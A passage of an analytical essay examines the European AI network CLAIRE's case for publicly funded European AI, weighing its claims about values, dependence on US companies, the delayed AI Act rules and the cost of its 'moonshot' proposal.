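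CLAIRE weakened its case by judging the law and the investment plan together. The size of the research budget doesn't affect whether a rule against biased hiring software is sound or a definition is well drafted. CLAIRE's members also stood to gain from more research funding, the remedy it stressed most. When the Commission ran another consultation on AI in late 2020, CLAIRE used its additional input to set out funding priorities.

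### Where the AI Act stands in late 2026

The final Act, which the EU published in July 2024, kept the risk-based approach that van den Hoven had praised. Its aim, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, is "to foster trustworthy AI in Europe". The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026.

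Rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and most of the rest of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The main exception is the rules for high-risk systems, which would make much of what the expert group wanted binding. The EU postponed these rules in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July. The rules for uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as surgical robots, start on 2 August 2028.

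A lack of technical standards was one reason for the delay. The Act sets broad requirements, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the others.

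This supports CLAIRE's 2020 request for standards and metrics, because the EU wrote its requirements well before anyone had agreed how to check them. It gives less support to CLAIRE's view that Europe needed more research money, since standards committees can be slow for many reasons besides a lack of research funding.

The amendment has critics on both sides. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Amnesty International (2026), with EDRi, Access Now and others, urged lawmakers to reject the amendment, saying it would weaken the Act and encourage industry lobbying.

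CAIRNE appears to have taken no public position on the amendment. On its vision page, it asks for "AI-friendly regulations" that foster innovation and ensure ethical compliance, which both supporters and opponents of the delay could accept. Informatics Europe, which also represents academic computer scientists, was more specific. It welcomed simplification but asked for fair access to data for non-profit research, independent peer review of the technical standards, and legal protection for academics who test systems for security flaws.

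## CLAIRE's contrast between Europe, the United States and China

CLAIRE has often argued for European AI by comparing Europe with the United States, and sometimes also with China, but the comparison has changed over time. In 2018 it was mostly about money and people. Hoos and colleagues pointed to huge private investment in America and a Chinese government plan for AI supremacy by 2030, and warned that Europe was losing talent to universities and companies elsewhere. They also listed Canada as a competitor. They mentioned a commitment to European values as a strength to build on, but did not claim that anyone else's AI had the wrong values.

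By June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, CLAIRE was objecting that Europe was coming to depend on a few foreign companies that built AI "mostly for short-term profit". It compared this to the 1990s, when the company Celera Genomics set out to sequence the human genome for commercial gain and a massive public effort kept the knowledge available to everyone. CLAIRE has the order of events wrong. The public Human Genome Project began in 1990, eight years before Celera existed, so governments were defending a lead, not catching up. As CLAIRE acknowledged, the United States also led that project, so it is more a precedent for public research than for European research.

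The June statement does not name China. In October 2023 Hoos and Irgens wrote in the magazine Science|Business that Europe had fallen further behind both the United States and China, but they explained only the American success. They thought US companies had concentrated people, computing power and data on clear objectives, a method they rather admired, and they criticised the Commission for scattering its money over many modest projects.

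A month later, values became central in *Moonshot in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a joint proposal by CLAIRE and euRobotics, Europe's main robotics association. The two associations called European values "markedly different" from those of countries such as the United States or China, and thought the difference mattered most in healthcare, education and law enforcement. They wanted Europeans to have trustworthy European alternatives to foreign generative AI by the end of the decade, and these would satisfy the EU expert group's seven requirements. A CERN for AI would run the effort. They put the cost at roughly 100 billion euros of public money between 2024 and 2029, about twelve times CERN's budget each year.

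In January 2026 Hoos and Irgens wrote about sovereignty in another Science|Business article, arguing that Europe had become "a technological vassal of a few major US technology companies". Most of the article is about institutions. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had announced a "CERN of AI" in February 2025, and they objected that her supercomputers and research calls had little in common with CERN, which has a treaty, stable public funding, independence from the Commission and a single main site. They mention neither China nor "human-centred" AI, but CLAIRE had not necessarily dropped either theme. JARA's *Disillusionment in the US*, a summary of an August 2025 interview with Hoos, still presents human-centred AI as Europe's opportunity, and RWTH Aachen, his university, lists a November 2025 item on independence from both the US and China.

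CLAIRE offers very little criticism of Chinese AI. In his longer interviews from 2022 to 2024, Hoos criticises American companies by name and in detail, but mentions China mainly as a competitor.

### The argument from values

CLAIRE never set out its case as a series of steps, but its 2023 texts amount to this:

- AI carries the values of the people who make it.
- The values of American and Chinese makers differ from Europe's.
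- Europe increasingly depends on their systems.
- Regulation alone cannot fix that.
- So Europe must build its own AI.

The way chatbots are trained explains how AI can carry values. In *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), the transcript of a Science Media Center Germany press briefing, Marcus Liwicki of Luleå University of Technology in Sweden explained that human raters mark which of a model's answers are better and which it should avoid. Developers then train the model on those judgements. If a pupil asks a chatbot whether schools should allow headscarves, the answer will depend partly on what the company told its raters to prefer.

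However, these values are a company's and only loosely a country's, since an American firm with different instructions would have produced a different chatbot. Science|Business' *Call for the EU to build publicly funded cutting-edge artificial intelligence* (2024) notes that OpenAI relied on low-paid workers in Kenya for this feedback, a practice Hoos called "scandalous".

The claim is also weaker for specialised tools. CLAIRE wrote about AI in general, although its argument fits chatbots best. A tumour detector, for example, learns from scans and diagnoses. Its makers choose how many false alarms to accept for each tumour it finds, but a hospital can often adjust that setting.

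A European developer could also take a foreign model whose internal settings are public and retrain it to answer differently, for far less money than starting from scratch. Hoos partly addressed this at the briefing, saying that an open model still doesn't show what data its makers trained it on or how it will behave when it matters, so the whole process of making it has to be transparent. This is a good reason to want transparent AI but not yet a reason to want European AI, since a university in California could be just as open.

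### Whether Europe's values are different

CLAIRE and euRobotics give no example from healthcare, education or law enforcement of the difference. Europe, the United States and China agree on a good deal, at least on paper. In June 2019 the G20 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed non-binding AI principles that call for a human-centred approach. Stanford University opened an Institute for Human-Centered AI in the same year. In a 2022 interview with Scholl, *We need a CERN for AI in Europe*, Hoos conceded that important American centres had committed themselves to human-centred AI, but said Europe had a critical mass of people working on it that was "pretty unique in the world". He was claiming a difference of degree, which is easier to defend than what CLAIRE wrote a year later.

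Europe, the United States and China have since moved apart on AI policy, whereas the moonshot's phrase "the United States or China" grouped the latter two together. In the 2025 essay *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, Mok describes an American approach that leaves AI largely to the market, a Chinese approach directed by the party-state, and a European approach based on rights and law. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, whose requirements included reporting safety tests. That July his administration published a plan for beating China in AI, which also proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal framework for managing AI risks. Three days later the Chinese premier presented a plan that called for international cooperation and for tackling algorithmic bias and discrimination.

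The Chinese plan sounds much more like the EU's ethics guidelines than the American plan does, so the values a country declares can be a poor guide to its AI. ISDP (2026), a Stockholm research institute, describes China's aims as faster innovation together with political stability and Party control. Borsci, Lehtola and colleagues (2022), in *Embedding artificial intelligence in society*, contrast the EU's emphasis on citizens' rights with a Chinese idea of governance in which AI serves to monitor and control people as well as to support them. CLAIRE's claim is therefore most convincing for law enforcement in China. However, CLAIRE did not make that argument, and almost everything it says about foreign AI concerns American companies, whose home country shares Europe's formal commitment to liberal democracy.

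European laboratories have not always acted in line with the contrast CLAIRE draws between Europe and China. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that many joint European-Chinese AI research projects had military or surveillance applications, such as target tracking and biometric recognition.

Europe's difference is easier to find in binding law. Mok noted in 2025 that the United States had no binding federal AI law. China does regulate, and Borsci and colleagues pointed out that its law on personal information resembled the EU's data protection rules in many respects, at least in what it required of companies. Europe differs from China more in whom its rules protect and whether they restrain the state than in having binding rules. The AI Act's ban on social scoring, for instance, covers public authorities. For now, the contrast with the United States is smaller in practice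 than on paper, because the EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

### Which European values?

CLAIRE gave no definite list of European values in 2018, and the moonshot proposal didn't include one either. CLAIRE and euRobotics came closest when they described Europe as an "egalitarian stronghold" that wants liberal democracy as its norm. In AIhub's *CLAIRE and euRobotics join forces on European AI “moonshot” proposal* (2023), Hoos spoke of "European values at their core", and Bernd Liepert, the president of euRobotics, named equality, democracy and trustworthiness, which few American developers would object to.

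Europeans also disagree with one another. French law forbids pupils in state schools to wear headscarves, while pupils in Germany may wear them, so a developer could not work out from "European values" how the chatbot should answer the pupil. Borsci and colleagues likewise argue that the Commission's 2020 white paper ignored social differences between member states, which might then take separate approaches and split the market.

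Jessica Heesen, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, said at the December 2023 briefing that values differ between cultures and people have to negotiate them. She noted that making a lot of money is a human value, and that right-wing populists have human values too. She was therefore wary of phrases like "human-centred AI", which make a system sound good merely because it has been aligned with humans. Hoos, who was also on the panel, agreed that the right question was whose values were meant. He criticised OpenAI, where he saw no sign of an effort to draw on a broad range of values.

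CLAIRE faces the same question, and its answer, as far as it has one, is that European AI should be "multicultural". Hoos told Science|Business that a public model should learn from material in many languages so that it could better respect cultural differences. This would be an improvement for speakers of smaller languages, but it also changes the goal, because a system that adapts to each culture does not carry a common set of European values. Companies abroad may well also find it profitable to adapt their systems to European customers.

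### Dependence and its limits

The evidence that Europe depends on foreign AI is strong. In her Straits Times column *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (2026), Soumaya Keynes counts one European system among the top 64 large language models. The gap in computing power is just as wide. In *CERN for AI* (2024), a report from a European think tank, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues calculated that the EU's public supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips, when Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

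Most of those 32,000 chips came from the American company Nvidia. A European model would remove the dependence on foreign models, but training it would still require American hardware. The moonshot budget was to pay for computing centres, but the proposal contains no plan for making chips.

CLAIRE went too far, however, when it wrote in June 2023 that technological dependence "quickly and necessarily" leads to economic and geopolitical dependence. That is only likely if the dependence is one-sided. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the world's leading chip manufacturers need, and Keynes credits its success with a 43% rise in Dutch machinery output in the year to September 2026. A country that supplies something indispensable has some protection against threats to cut off its own supplies. *The AI Storm* (2026), by the Brussels university centre CSDS, accordingly recommends putting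 Europe's industrial strengths first while still investing in every layer of AI, from hardware upwards, to reduce dependence.

### What regulation can do

In the June 2023 statement, CLAIRE expected the AI Act to protect people from harmful uses "at least to some measure", but argued that rules without innovation would not reduce Europe's dependence. This is plainly right, because a law that keeps bad products off the market cannot produce good ones.

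Regulation might still address the concern about values. Europe's market is so large that many multinationals followed its data protection law everywhere, and other governments copied it. Scholars call this the "Brussels effect". If AI companies did the same, foreign systems would comply with European law and Europe would not have to build its own. Mok thinks the effect is weaker for AI because the United States and China now put competition first and many countries want their own models.

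CLAIRE's case is stronger if the two concerns are joined. If hospitals across Europe relied on one American model, and its maker would sooner withdraw it than comply with a new safety rule, lawmakers without a substitute would be tempted to drop the rule. With a European model available, even a somewhat worse one, they could insist on the rule. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly argues that the EU can credibly uphold its regulatory model only if it also backs its own AI companies and infrastructure.

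This version of the argument assumes only that a foreign supplier's interests may at some point conflict with European law, so it holds even if Americans and Europeans have the same values. It also justifies only a less ambitious project than the moonshot, since a substitute can be good enough to switch to without leading the world.

### Whether European AI would be trustworthy

CLAIRE and euRobotics promised that AI systems built in Europe would satisfy the seven requirements, which existing generative AI did not. But Juijn and colleagues, who support a CERN for AI, describe making the most advanced AI safe and reliable as "an unsolved scientific problem", and building the systems in Europe would not alone solve it. They argue that Europe should fund several different lines of research on the problem and not gamble on profit-driven foreign companies to solve it.

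Hoos has explained why he expects a public European model to be safer. He told Science|Business that the technology giants put restraints on their systems "more or less as band aids", without understanding what lay beneath. A public project, he argued, would not have to rush out a product to satisfy investors. It would use a smaller, carefully chosen body of data, avoid exploiting workers, and add logical reasoning to make the model more reliable. Some of these choices would make a system fairer to the people whose work goes into it, however well it performed. But in 2024 nobody had tested at the necessary scale whether they would also make it safer. Language models have since become far more reliable than Hoos expected at the time.

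Hoos also wanted to publish the model openly so that others could build on it. Some scientists fear that anyone could strip out its safeguards and use it to help make biological weapons. Juijn and colleagues recommend a more cautious policy of openness where responsible and security where necessary. An openly published model would advance CLAIRE's "AI for All", but its makers could not recall it if it turned out to be dangerous.

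CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted the project to have a goal that was "easily assessed as complete". It is easy to check whether a European alternative exists, but the seven requirements set no threshold for meeting them. Borsci and colleagues find them broad and unspecific, and say there is too little guidance on how to test a system against them. They cite a European survey of 1,215 people with a stake in AI, in which 95% doubted that anyone could ensure trustworthiness.

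### A race for safe AI

The moonshot proposal ends with a call to enter "a race that we cannot afford to lose". This is hard to reconcile with its demand for safe systems, because people in a race have a reason to skip tests. Public funding would remove the pressure from investors that Hoos worries about, but a 2030 deadline and a fear of falling behind also create pressure.

Earlier in 2023, Hoos had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he said the pause would give people time to find the weaknesses in current systems and work out what rules those systems needed. At the briefing on 1 December, less than a month after the moonshot proposal, he said that research aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or exceeds people across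 the full range of human intelligence, should be illegal. He thought society was nowhere near ready to handle such AI responsibly, however far off it might be. He compared such a ban to the one on human cloning.

These positions are compatible as long as Europe's alternatives stay well short of human-level AI. But CLAIRE and euRobotics wanted alternatives to the systems that foreign companies were building, and those companies were not going to stop at the limit Hoos favoured. Given Hoos's views, it is surprising that the proposal has no rule for when Europe should stop following them.

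The talk of a race also fits poorly with CLAIRE's wish for partners. The moonshot was to be open to Canada, Japan and "possibly the United States", although CLAIRE had just described the values of the United States and China as markedly different from Europe's. Hoos told the Humboldt Foundation that a European centre should be open to the whole world and work for the public good. A shared international laboratory could take the time to test its systems properly, and it would be more like the genome project than a European bid to catch up is.

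### How far Europe is from the 2030 goal

Half of the moonshot's six-year funding period has passed. According to Euronews' *US vs China* (2026), the EU still lacks the chips, infrastructure and homegrown models to compete on equal terms. On 30 November 2026 the EU's special envoy for industrial AI presented a strategy to the Commission. The envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). The envoy asked for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment.

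Estimates of what catching up would cost vary widely. In 2023 Hoos put the cost of a central AI institute at about 10 billion euros; the moonshot, a much larger programme, came to 100 billion. In January 2024 he thought that "small billions" would pay for a public model and the computers to train it. Juijn and colleagues proposed 30 to 35 billion over three years for competitive computing. Keynes mentions a figure of roughly 800 billion euros over three years for a European frontier model, and compares the idea to her own dream of becoming an Olympic sprinter. The annual cost of that model would be 16 times what CLAIRE and euRobotics asked for per year.

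The sums are for different things, and the later ones reflect how much more computing power leading models now need. Still, the trend is bad for CLAIRE's plan, because matching the leaders would probably now take more than 100 billion euros, and Europe has not raised even that much for a single centre.

There are obstacles besides money. Science|Business cites two earlier projects as reasons for caution in Brussels: Quaero, a Franco-German attempt in the 2000s to build an alternative to Google's search engine, and Gaia-X, a long-delayed European data infrastructure project. It also warns that planners could burden a public AI project with so many demands, from ethics to robotics to the needs of small firms, that it never produces anything. Hoos responds by citing Airbus, which most experts had expected to fail against Boeing. He admits that he worries about European bureaucracy, but says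 he is more worried about dependence.

Airbus is an encouraging example of European governments backing a manufacturer until it could compete. Unlike aircraft buyers, however, buyers of trustworthy AI would have to wait for someone to invent a test of whether the product was trustworthy. A European chatbot that only matched its American rivals would also fall short of the moonshot's standard, because CLAIRE believed those rivals did not meet all of its requirements.
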